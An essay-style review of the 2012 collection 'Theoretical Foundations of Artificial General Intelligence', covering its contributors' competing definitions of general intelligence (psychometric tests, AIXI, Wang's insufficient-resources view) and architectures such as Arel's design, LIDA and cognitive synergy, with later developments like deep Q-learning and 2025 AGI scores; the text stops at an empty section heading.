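# Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence (2012), edited by Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel

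## What the book is, who wrote it and how it has been used

*Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) is a collection of sixteen chapters by researchers trying to build machines with general intelligence, or to work out what building them would involve. Its editors were Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, and Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran the AI company Novamente. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with general-purpose ability that extends to new kinds of problem. The term also names the research field that pursues it. Even an excellent chess program is not AGI, because nothing in it would help with reading a contract.

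Atlantis Press published the hardcover on 1 September 2012 and the paperback on 15 October 2014. The book has 334 pages and is volume 4 of the series Atlantis Thinking Machines, edited by Kai-Uwe Kühnberger, a cognitive scientist at the University of Osnabrück. Wang and Goertzel asked their contributors to write for readers with some scientific background but no expertise in AGI. They had considered writing the whole book themselves but decided against it because they thought they would inevitably press their own view of the field on the reader.

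### The community behind it

The field was small, and its members kept meeting one another. In his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in February 2026), Wang dates the field's beginning to an edited book with the same title, which Goertzel and the software developer Cassio Pennachin began to compile in 2001. That book carries a 2007 copyright, but Springer released the hardcover on 30 November 2006, so citations use either year. Most of the contributors had written their chapters in 2002 and 2003.

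About forty researchers attended a workshop in Washington DC, held on 20 and 21 May 2006 according to the computer science bibliography dblp. Goertzel and Wang edited the resulting volume, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). A conference series began at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. According to the journal's statement of purpose, on the publishing platform Reference Global, people still pursuing the original aim of AI needed a new name for it because mainstream AI had turned to problem-specific solutions.

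The same people took part in several of these ventures. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who both contributed to the 2012 book, had supplied mathematical theory for the Springer collection. Stan Franklin, another contributor, presented his architecture at the 2006 workshop and edited the first conference proceedings with Wang and Goertzel. Kühnberger, the series editor, co-edited the 2013 conference proceedings with Wang, according to Wang's *Curriculum Vitae*. Wang had been developing NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a formal model of general intelligence, since the mid-1980s, according to *Scholar in residence Pei Wang*, a profile by the Stockholm research centre Digital Futures. The book's contributors disagree with one another, but they had already decided that the enterprise makes sense, so the book does not offer sixteen independent opinions on that question.

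Goertzel wrote in his preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* that the field was broadening beyond mathematical and conceptual ideas and becoming a practical pursuit. He was confident that another volume in two or three years would show dramatic further advance. Apart from conference proceedings, the next collection he and Wang edited was the 2012 volume, which looks slightly odd after that prediction because it took five years and returned to theory.

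### The editors' case

Wang and Goertzel begin their introduction by describing how AI research moved away from its original goal. In the mid-twentieth century, the founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines with a capacity comparable to that of the human mind. Ambitious attempts followed, including the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that simulated human thought, and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, but they failed to reach their goals. Most researchers became wary of projects on that scale and turned to single domains or single mental functions. The editors call the products of this work "narrow AI".

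Wang and Goertzel quote a favourable view of this change from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook: researchers now build on existing theories and rest their claims on theorems or hard experimental evidence. Wang and Goertzel do not deny this gain, but they complain that each theorem or experiment concerns a narrow domain or a specific process. They say the field has broken into fragments, and that combining them into one coherent system is hard, "if possible at all".

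The AGI programme therefore depends on the claim that nobody will get a general-purpose system by bundling special-purpose ones, and that such a system needs a different design from the start. The editors report that most AGI researchers believe this, but they offer little argument for it beyond the fragmentation they have just described. That evidence is weaker than the claim, since a scattered field could have failed to assemble its parts only because few people had tried, and not because the parts cannot fit. In his online introduction, Wang lists three routes that people have taken to AGI, including a "hybrid" strategy in which researchers first develop separate functions and then connect them. He says the difficulty with this strategy is making the different theories and techniques compatible, but he does not call it hopeless.

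The editors' scepticism about bundling narrow programs together now looks sound. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, show what Wang calls astonishing capability in many domains, and a single network does what would otherwise have taken a bundle of such programs. But this breadth came out of mainstream machine learning, where Wang and Goertzel had seen little progress towards it. Wang now complains that many people equate AGI with language models and have never heard of the alternatives.

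The editors used "general" to mean that a system can apply its intelligence in various environments. They did not require it to work in every environment or to give answers that are always correct or optimal, so the objection that no finite machine can solve everything does not apply. They admit that this definition is loose, and they treat the question of what exactly AGI is as part of the field's subject matter.

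The same openness explains the plural "Foundations" in the title, since no single theory of AGI had wide acceptance in 2012. Wang and Goertzel thought the matter urgent even for engineers, because every project rests on some idea of what intelligence is. If that idea is wrong, the error will sooner or later show up in the system, where clever programming can rarely fix it. A theory also gives builders some way to set milestones and compare systems. In their account, a shared attitude held the field together without a common theory. Its members treat AI as one problem and think it possible to attack that problem now.

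### Terms and contributors

Many of the chapters presuppose a few terms from AI and cognitive science. An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and acts on it. A robot that sees a room and moves through it is an agent, and so is a program that reads the state of a game and chooses a move. Some agents also receive a reward, a number that measures how well they are doing, such as the score in a game. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. It acts, receives its next observation together with a reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. Much of the difficulty comes from delayed rewards. A good move early in a chess game may bring a reward only at the end, and the agent then has to work out which of its many moves led to it.

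A cognitive architecture is a blueprint of a whole mind. It describes the mind's parts, such as memory and attention, and how they work together, but leaves a great deal open. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) illustrate this with a doctor's practice in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*. The routine of gathering symptoms, making a provisional diagnosis, prescribing and checking the result stays the same from patient to patient, but the doctor's knowledge changes, for instance when one supposed disease turns out to be two. Wang and Goertzel consider starting from such a blueprint the clearest difference between an AGI project and a conventional one.

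They sort the chapters into three groups in their introduction, though the table of contents has no such divisions:

- **Objectives:** Nicholas Cassimatis (cognitive science); Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato (logic and cognitive science); Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck (software engineering); Marcus Hutter (mathematical theory of AI).
- **Approaches:** Itamar Arel (machine learning); Usef Faghihi and Stan Franklin (cognitive modelling); Ben Goertzel, Matthew Iklé and Jared Wigmore (mathematics and AGI design); Kristinn Thórisson (AI systems); Bas Steunebrink and Jürgen Schmidhuber (machine learning and self-modifying programs).
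- **Challenges:** Tsvi Achler (pattern recognition); Maricarmen Martinez and colleagues (analogy and mathematical reasoning); Joscha Bach (cognitive science); Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti (robotics and philosophy of mind); Richard Loosemore (cognitive science).

The editors' introduction and a closing chapter by Wang, on how to judge theories of intelligence, make up the sixteen.

The authors in the first group have different goals. Cassimatis wants a science of how unintelligent parts produce human intelligence, while Bringsjord and Licato propose giving machines tests that psychologists made for people. Adams and Burbeck treat the octopus as an early step towards the human mind. Hutter defines an ideal agent mathematically and ignores biology. The authors in the second group disagree about how much a designer should fix in advance. Arel uses one module for perception and one for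 action, while Faghihi and Franklin use many more, which they take from theories in psychology. Thórisson wants the system to grow its own architecture, and Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The third group is more varied. Each chapter covers a faculty that its authors consider essential to AGI: recognition, creativity, emotion or consciousness, which gets two chapters.

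None of the sixteen chapters is about safety, which the editors did not count among the foundations. The community had already discussed the subject. The 2006 workshop ended with a panel on how to ensure responsible AGI, and the first conference proceedings, Wang, Goertzel and Franklin's *Artificial general intelligence, 2008*, included papers on ethical implications.

### Two claims by the publisher

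The publisher advertised the book as the very first AGI collection to focus on theoretical, conceptual and philosophical issues. That is probably fair if it means the first collection devoted mainly to theory, but two earlier collections also contained theory. Goertzel's preface to the workshop volume, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the Springer collection as containing mathematical theory and work on the nature of intelligence, and the workshop volume opens its discussion with a survey of some seventy definitions of intelligence. Both books mixed theory with reports on particular systems; one chapter of the workshop volume describes how Goertzel's software learned to play fetch in a simulated world. Wang and Goertzel make a more modest claim than their publisher, saying that the AGI literature already held many discussions of theory, often highly technical and tied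 to the engineering of a specific system, and that a more accessible book would be a useful supplement.

The other claim is that all the authors were actively developing AGI projects, which would set the book apart from theoretical cognitive science. This is true of several of them. Wang had NARS, Goertzel had Novamente, and Franklin had an architecture called LIDA. Thórisson's work led to AERA, a system that starts from a small amount of hand-written code and which Wang still lists among the representative active projects in 2026. Hutter's AIXI is also on that list, but it is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent that no computer can run exactly, so it is a stretch to call it a project under development.

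Other chapters give the claim little support. Cassimatis proposes a new subfield of cognitive science with its own standards of research. Loosemore analyses the concept of consciousness, and Chella and Manzotti survey other people's attempts to produce something like it in machines. These chapters are close to the theoretical cognitive science from which the publisher wanted to distinguish the book, though their authors may well have had systems in their laboratories.

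### How people have used it

The book appears on several reading lists, most of them drawn up by its editors. Goertzel's *AGI Curriculum* includes it among readings about AGI itself. Wang puts it under contemporary AGI research, the last topic in *Suggested Education for Future AGI Researchers*, a plan that covers roughly twenty-five one-semester courses. The syllabus *Artificial General Intelligence, Fall 2022*, for a doctoral course in Stockholm University's psychology department, lists Wang's closing chapter as required reading. But Wang was one of the course's three teachers, and he wrote or co-wrote seven of the eight items on the main list.

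When Pei Wang taught *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) at Temple University, his main textbook was his own monograph on the logic behind NARS, not this collection. The AGI Society's *General Introductions* page recommends the opening chapters of the two earlier collections but omits this one. The subject has also changed considerably since the book appeared. Boston University's course of the same title (2025) opened with three lectures on foundation models, the large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A search found no published reviews of the book.

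Researchers have mostly cited individual chapters. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026), a paper on identity and self-modification, cites the chapter by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, took an interest in two of the chapters.

De los Riscos and colleagues cite the volume as a whole in their working paper of March 2026, in a group of six references to formal frameworks for AGI. Hutter is an author of four of the other five, and the label suits his chapter better than it suits most of the book, much of which offers no formal framework. They cite the book only as a number in a bracket, but their project is very close to what Wang and Goertzel called for in 2012, when they told the field that comparing its competing foundations was very important. De los Riscos and colleagues want to compare AGI architectures using category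 theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. They treat an architecture as a specification of which components may exist and how they may connect, and a concrete agent as one permitted way of filling in that specification. A translation between two architectures would then show exactly what they have in common and where they differ. The paper works through reinforcement learning, two further learning architectures and AIXI. De los Riscos and colleagues say they are attempting this because no formal framework for comparing AGI architectures yet exists.

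## What counts as general intelligence

The editors left the definition of AGI open, and the four chapters they grouped under objectives define it in incompatible ways.

### Human competence

Nicholas Cassimatis, whose chapter follows the introduction to Wang and Goertzel's collection, uses human-level intelligence as his standard. A system meets it if it can deal with the same situations as a human equally well. Cassimatis thinks the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, is the wrong standard because a system can have human-level intelligence without being mistaken for a human. He points out that the aeroplane was an advance in artificial flight even though nobody mistook it for a bird.

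He gives three examples of what a theory of intelligence has to explain. The qualification problem is how people recognise exceptions almost instantly, though nobody can have learned them all in advance. A hill symbol on a map means there is a hill at that spot, unless developers have since levelled it or the map shows shifting sand dunes. These exceptions have exceptions too, because the dunes may belong to a carefully preserved historical site. The relevance problem is how people find, often in less than a second, the few things they know that bear on a remark or a scene. The integration problem is that some tasks require logic, probability and memory together, while the best models of each use very different methods of computation.

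Cassimatis doubted that cognitive science would solve these problems, because its standards did not require researchers to try. A cognitive modeller typically writes a program that imitates people at some task, then checks how closely its reaction times and error rates match theirs. Cassimatis compared this to studying birds by predicting how fast they flap their wings from their weight and speed, without knowing how they stay in the air. The Wright brothers' plane would have failed by that standard because its wings did not flap, and if the brothers had tried to meet it, they might have lost decades studying flapping. He thought fitting models to data made sense when several known programs could do a task and the question was which one the brain used. But no program in 2012 was as intelligent as a person, so modellers first had to explain the most basic fact, that people are intelligent.

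Cassimatis imagined a program that could discuss someone's schedule as well as a human assistant, and he argued that scientists should welcome it even if its error rates were unlike ours. Language models now hold such conversations. Cassimatis also expected the designers of such a program to have found out how to pick the right knowledge from millions of pieces, which would give cognitive science powerful new ideas. But the developers of language models got this ability by training networks on vast amounts of text, and they can only partly explain how the networks do it.

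His definition also leaves open which situations matter. He allowed that a machine might fail in some merely because it lacks hands or a face, and that somebody would eventually have to decide which ones count. He put this off because machines were so far from the human level, but it now has to be settled.

### Psychometric AGI and the Piaget-MacGuyver Room

In their chapter of Wang and Goertzel's book, Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato let psychologists decide which situations matter. They propose psychometric AGI, which is based on psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, usually by tests. Under this proposal, a system is generally intelligent if and only if it can excel at all established, validated tests of normal human cognition, even tests that are new to it. They trace the idea to Allen Newell, who suggested in 1973 that researchers build a single program to take a standard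 intelligence test.

Most of the difficulty comes from requiring that the tests be new. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human player, and its successor Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Bringsjord and Licato call both intelligent but not generally intelligent, because the engineers knew the final test from the start and rehearsed for it repeatedly.

"Psychometric Artificial General Intelligence: The Piaget-MacGuyver Room" defines general intelligence through tests set in an imaginary room. The room is named after Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development, and MacGyver (misspelled in the title), a television hero who escapes from trouble with whatever objects are at hand. It might contain weights, marbles, magnets, familiar shapes and human helpers. The engineers learn what is in the room but not what the test will be. A system counts as generally intelligent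 if and only if it can succeed on any test that an examiner could build from the room's contents.

Bringsjord and Licato's worked example is Piaget's magnet test, which Bärbel Inhelder and Piaget described in *The Growth of Logical Thinking* (1958). A metal bar rotates on a disc in the middle of a board, with pairs of boxes opposite each other around it. The boxes differ in colour and weight, and one pair hides magnets. A child spins the disc, sees that the bar always comes to rest pointing at the same pair, and has to find out why. If she suspects weight, she can predict that the bar will point at the heaviest boxes wherever she puts them, and try another idea if it doesn't. Psychologists call this way of testing a hypothesis hypothetico-deduction. An analogy may supply the hypothesis, for instance if the bar reminds her of a compass needle. Bringsjord and Licato call the combination analogico-deduction,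 and they simulate it with two linked programs, one for constructing arguments and one for drawing analogies. The simulation illustrates the reasoning they have in mind, but it is not evidence that a machine could cope with the room, because they chose the test themselves.

They also state the criterion inconsistently. A system must be able to pass *any* test from the room, yet they say we can safely call it generally intelligent if it passes what Piaget assembles. No number of passes would show that it can pass every test, but a single failure would show that it can't, which seems harsh on a system that fails only the last of a thousand. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, makes the related objection that pass-or-fail tests give no scale on which to compare two systems or notice a small improvement. He favours psychometric benchmarks that yield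 a number, and he classes the room with the tests he is arguing against.

Besold (2014), in *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, makes two objections to Bringsjord's earlier versions of the idea. The first is that only finitely many intelligence tests are accepted at any time, so an engineer could build a separate module for each and a switch to select among them. The room answers this well, since nobody can build a module for a test that does not exist yet. The second objection, which is harder to meet, is that psychometric tests measure intelligence only indirectly, through performances that correlate in humans with what people take intelligence to be. A machine might excel at all the tests, much as a person with savant syndrome excels at a few, without having whatever the tests stand in for. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*,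 likewise warn AGI researchers against relying on the psychometric concept of general intelligence, which comes from a different kind of psychology than the cognitive science AI has traditionally been tied to.

### The AGI score of October 2025

The psychometric approach came back with much more publicity thirteen years later. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities, among them mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and speed, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of an overall score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

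OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores can't be used to judge what the systems of late 2026 can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues settle Cassimatis's question about the body by stipulation, leaving out motor skills and touch. They also meet McPherson's demand for a scale. They are less strict about novelty than Bringsjord and Licato. They specify a collection of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions and invite testers to use the best evaluations available, but a developer can still read the list of abilities and train for each one. Gignac (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, would say that success after such preparation shows artificial achievement or expertise, but not yet intelligence.

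The sharpest criticism so far is of how the scores are averaged. A plain average lets strength in one area make up for having no ability at all in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however good it is at mathematics. He recalculates the scores using a range of averages, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, which drops towards zero if any single score does. He then averages the results, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

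Fourati is right that the plain average is too forgiving, but his own figures depend partly on a technical choice. The geometric mean, halfway along his range, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the result zero. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had made that number a thousand times smaller, the 16% would have halved, with no change in what GPT-5 can do. His main point, that a large part of the gap between 57% and 24% comes from one missing ability, still holds.

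### The octopus and the ladder

An octopus would do badly on almost everything in that battery, but it learns quickly from its own experience and retains what it learns, which is the one ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. In *Beyond the Octopus*, Adams and Burbeck (2012) use the animal to distinguish general intelligence from the human kind. Octopuses are highly intelligent but asocial, so everything an octopus has learned dies with it. Humans gather far more complex information and share it with their families, communities and wider culture. Adams and Burbeck describe a "ladder of intelligence", with several distinct levels of reasoning and information sharing between octopuses and humans.

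The ladder implies a research plan as well as a classification. As Wang and Goertzel summarise it, builders should reach each rung before trying the next. Language models do not fit that plan well, because their developers started near the top, with the written record of human culture. The systems acquired language and mathematics without first learning to find their way around a physical world as an octopus does. The order of the rungs is therefore not compulsory, but the zero for memory suggests that a system that skips a low rung may still lack what it would have gained there. I see this less as a refutation of the ladder than as a reason to read it as a checklist.

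### Hutter's ideal agent

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, leaves animals and people aside. A model of human intelligence will probably be messy, he concedes, but ideal rational behaviour captures the essence and allows an exact definition. His informal starting point is that intelligence is an agent's ability to perform well in a large range of environments. AIXI is the agent that maximises a formal version of that measure. It lives for *m* cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and it chooses the action as follows:

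$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easier to read from right to left. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about the world that takes the agent's actions and produces the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum includes every program that reproduces the agent's whole past together with one possible future. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long has a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ(*q*), so each additional bit halves the weight, which expresses Ockham's preference for simple hypotheses numerically. AIXI discards a program only if it contradicts what has happened, however long the program is.

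The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The sums to its left average that total over the possible futures, and each "max" is the agent's choice of the best action at that point. The sums and "max" terms alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action, not its expected reward.

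Suppose one step is left and two programs fit the past, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the short program is true and 0 if the long one is. Action B gives 0 if the short program is true and 3 if the long one is.

| | Short program (0.8) | Long program (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
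| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Action B | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

AIXI picks A. If an observation had already ruled out the short program, the long one would have had all the weight, and AIXI would have picked B for an expected reward of 3. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way, which in theory is enough.

No computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a long time will ever produce its next output. At best, a computer can generate guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. Hutter accepts this and describes AIXI as more a definition than an algorithm, a gold standard for practical programs. He compares it to the exact theory of perfect play in games, from which programmers derive workable shortcuts.

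The best approximation of AIXI that Hutter could report was a program called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of statistical models, borrowed from data compression, and samples possible futures instead of working through every one. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, by trial and error and without being given the rules. Hutter thought this answered the complaint that his work was only theory. It showed that one learning program could handle several quite different games. But the program works because it gives up the set of all programs, which is what made AIXI general, so its success is weak evidence for AIXI itself.

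Hutter himself later raised a different objection. In 2012 he called AIXI optimal partly because it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every way of behaving is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, even pressing the same button for ever. For any rule of behaviour, some environment rewards following it exactly and penalises any departure from it, so no other rule can do as well in every environment.

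Leike and Hutter also found a problem with the choice of *U*. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a perverse language can make a strange world look simple. AIXI may then put so much weight on a world that punishes any departure from some fixed routine that it never tries anything else, and never discovers its mistake. In the 2012 chapter, Hutter had allowed "any reasonable *U*" without saying what makes one reasonable. He and Leike concluded that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to the choice of *U*. This is a serious retreat from the 2012 chapter, which presented the theory as complete and essentially unique.

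### Wang's criteria and his own answer

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) offers an explanation of why such answers do not converge. Every definition of AI requires a machine to resemble the human mind in some respect, which may be the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the capability to solve hard problems, separate functions such as learning and planning, or a general principle of rationality. Wang argues that these aims do not lead to the same result, because pursuing one leads to design decisions that hinder another. In his scheme, Hutter's theory belongs with the definitions by principle, while those of Cassimatis and of Bringsjord and Licato fit best under capability.

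The recent dispute over whether AGI has arrived supports his view. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper compared this claim with five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Psychometric definitions and those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without data on how much human labour the systems replace. One person did the scoring and the evidence is already old, so the individual results may have changed, but the disagreement would remain because the definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones adds that companies have a financial stake in the choice of definition, and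 proposes asking who wrote each one and who may revise it.

If better evidence cannot settle the matter, researchers need another way to compare theories. In the book's closing chapter, *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2012) proposes three criteria. A theory should be correct, meaning faithful to what we know about human intelligence. It should also be concrete about how to build a machine, and compact in its structure. He wants a balance among the three because improving a theory on one can weaken it on another.

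Hutter's theory is by far the most compact of the four and has the weakest claim to correctness in Wang's sense, though Hutter could reply that he never meant to describe humans. Its concreteness is debatable because the formula is fully specified but nobody can build what it describes. Bringsjord and Licato's account is deliberately close to human intelligence, and it is concrete about how to examine a machine but much less so about how to make one. Cassimatis offers a compact definition and a good list of problems, but no mechanism for solving them. Adams and Burbeck's ladder at least gives builders an order of work, though no single principle connects its steps.

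Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He had argued for this definition well before the book, for example in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper of 2006. He regards this insufficiency as normal for any real mind, which has limited processing power and faces problems that arise at any moment, cannot wait, and are sometimes unlike anything it has met. An intelligent system copes by drawing on its experience and using its limited time where that seems most useful. On this view, a program that sorts a list perfectly by a fixed procedure is not intelligent, and neither is AIXI, which has unlimited time to consider every hypothesis. Hutter treats the shortage of resources as an obstacle to implementing the ideal, whereas Wang thinks there would be no need for intelligence without that shortage.

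I find Wang's definition the better description of people and animals, but it is harder to apply because it gives no numerical score and doesn't specify how well a system has to adapt. Wang also draws a conclusion from it that seems too strong. He argues that if intelligence is a matter of principles, whoever builds an intelligent machine must already understand them, and the machine will stay comprehensible even if it is more powerful than we are at particular problems. Yet Hutter's principle can be written in one line, and he still listed how AIXI would behave in human society as an open question.

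## How to build a general mind

Even with a definition of intelligence, an engineer must still decide what to build. Some of the book's contributors proposed designs for a whole mind. Others started from a single ability, such as recognition or consciousness, that they thought every general mind must have.

### Arel's two modules

Arel's design has a perception module and an action module. Both learn, and Wang and Goertzel explain in their introduction that the designer plans them together from the start. Perception relies on deep learning, in which a many-layered network turns raw data into increasingly abstract features, such as edges, then shapes, then objects. The action module uses reinforcement learning to find out which response leads to reward in each situation. In another essay, which Rapaport quotes in *On Arel's "The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence"*,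 Arel calls deep learning a "scalable situation inference engine".

Reinforcement learning needs an engine of that kind because a learner can use its experience only if it recognizes when its present situation resembles an earlier one. A grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256 to the power of 7,056 forms. A program that kept a separate record for every picture would almost never see the same one twice. If a deep network reduces the picture to something like the positions of a ball and a bat, a modest number of games covers most of what can happen.

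Hutter remarked in his own chapter that a single algorithm able to learn hundreds of arcade games would be "sensational". In December 2013, fifteen months after the hardcover came out, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind described a step in that direction in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program received only the screen and the score. A deep network took in the last four frames and gave each joystick action a number, *Q*, which estimated the total reward to come if the program chose that action. After each move, training pulled the estimate towards a better-informed target:

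$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the reward the move just earned, *s′* is the new screen, *a′* ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the move earned 1 point, the best estimate on the new screen is 10, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the network had estimated 8, training raises that estimate slightly towards 10. Over many games, these updates spread the value of a late reward back to the early moves that made it possible.

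The program learned seven games, beating earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. By 2015 an improved version was playing 49 games with the same settings, and on 29 of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score. It scored no points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of correct actions before earning any. In 2020 another DeepMind program, Agent57, passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.

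These results support Arel's combination, but they are less general than they sound, because DeepMind trained a fresh network for each game. The one that mastered *Pong* had no training in *Breakout*. Still, the combination soon became standard. Li's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) listed both representation and reward among the six core elements of reinforcement learning. Arel also devoted a section to neuromorphic devices, chips whose circuits imitate neurons, as a way of scaling up, but researchers did most of the scaling on graphics processors.

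### LIDA's cycle

LIDA, Faghihi and Franklin's architecture, has separate parts for perception, working memory, memory of past events, procedural memory (how to do things) and action selection. Another part, which they call "consciousness", follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In that theory, many unconscious processes compete, and the winner's content becomes available to all the others.

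Everything in LIDA happens in a short repeated cycle. Suppose a LIDA robot is carrying a tray down a corridor when a child runs out of a door. In the perceiving phase, detectors respond to the moving shape, and the robot recognises a child and retrieves memories of similar events. In the attending phase, small programs, each of which detects one kind of content, enter parts of the scene into a competition, and LIDA broadcasts the strongest part, presumably the child, to every module at once. In the acting phase, procedural memory offers actions that suit this content, such as stopping or swerving, and the robot selects one. The modules also learn from the broadcast, and the cycle starts again. Deliberate planning takes many cycles. Franklin, in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, put the human rate at five to ten cycles a second.

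LIDA is one of the most thoroughly described designs in the field. By the time of *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, it had been in development for over a decade and had been described in some seventy-five papers. The group also built software agents that reproduce human experimental data on basic psychological tasks. Earlier in the book, Cassimatis dismissed that kind of evidence as premature. Matching human data on a simple task makes LIDA's cognitive cycle more plausible as psychology, but it gives little reason to think that a LIDA agent could plan a journey or learn a trade.

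### Synergy, and why progress might be invisible

In *The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel, Iklé and Wigmore (2012) combine LIDA with several other architectures in a diagram of the mind. Working memory and the cognitive cycle come from LIDA, and motivation comes from Joscha Bach and Dietrich Dörner's Psi model. The diagram also draws on James Albus's model of an intelligent robot, Aaron Sloman's high-level plan of the mind and Goertzel's own work on deliberate thought. They argue that these architectures are fundamentally compatible and differ mostly in which part of cognition they emphasise.

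Even if a diagram shows a place for every part of a mind, the parts may be unable to use one another's results. "Cognitive synergy" is supposed to prevent this by having processes help each other solve problems that would stop them alone. For example, a logical reasoner may face thousands of possible next steps and have no way to choose among them. A memory of similar problems could narrow the choice to a handful. If the memory holds nothing similar, the reasoner might rework the problem into a form that matches something in it.

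Goertzel and his co-authors also ask in the chapter why partial progress towards human-level AGI is so hard to measure. Goertzel and Wigmore had already given an answer in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), a post on Goertzel's blog. They list some candidate tests: making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. Some researchers think a given test captures the central problem, while others expect a narrow program to pass it by a trick.

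Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation begins with a deliberately simplified case in which human-level AGI needs ten components. The system works with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six. They then add a stronger assumption, "tricky cognitive synergy", that for any particular task some much simpler program will do better than those six components. Parts that have to cooperate are harder to build than parts that work alone, and they say this was their experience with OpenCog, their own system. If they are right, a half-finished AGI will do worse than narrow programs on every test, so poor results need not mean that its builders are taking the wrong approach.

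A project on the wrong path would produce the same poor results. Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they have proved nothing, but they deny wanting to avoid tests. In the comments, Goertzel says he would accept a test in which competing systems had to learn a wide variety of tasks that nobody had announced in advance. He predicts that systems would score very poorly until they reached some critical level of completeness, and then score much higher. But nobody can say beforehand where that level lies, so any failure could mean that the system needs one more component. Richard Loosemore, who wrote the book's chapter on consciousness, replies that the difficulty probably extends inside the components too. He proposes staying as close as possible to the human design, because evolution has already produced one that works.

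In another exchange under the post, a reader asked about the Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of a large sample of Wikipedia. Goertzel answered that small gains would come from tweaking the probability models in existing compressors, which would not lead to anything interesting, and that intermediate progress might not be feasible. But compressing text and predicting it are the same problem. A program that gives the next word a probability *p* can store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Developers train language models to reduce the number of bits needed, and the models became useful at many tasks long before they were good at most of them. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score is intermediate progress of the kind Goertzel doubted.

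He and Wigmore stated the hypothesis about human-level AGI in general, and said it could hold even for systems without distinguishable parts, so it would be hard for him to argue that it excludes language models because they are not made of cooperating components. The only other way to save it is to insist that language models are not a step towards AGI, which is the point in dispute.

### Recognition and creativity

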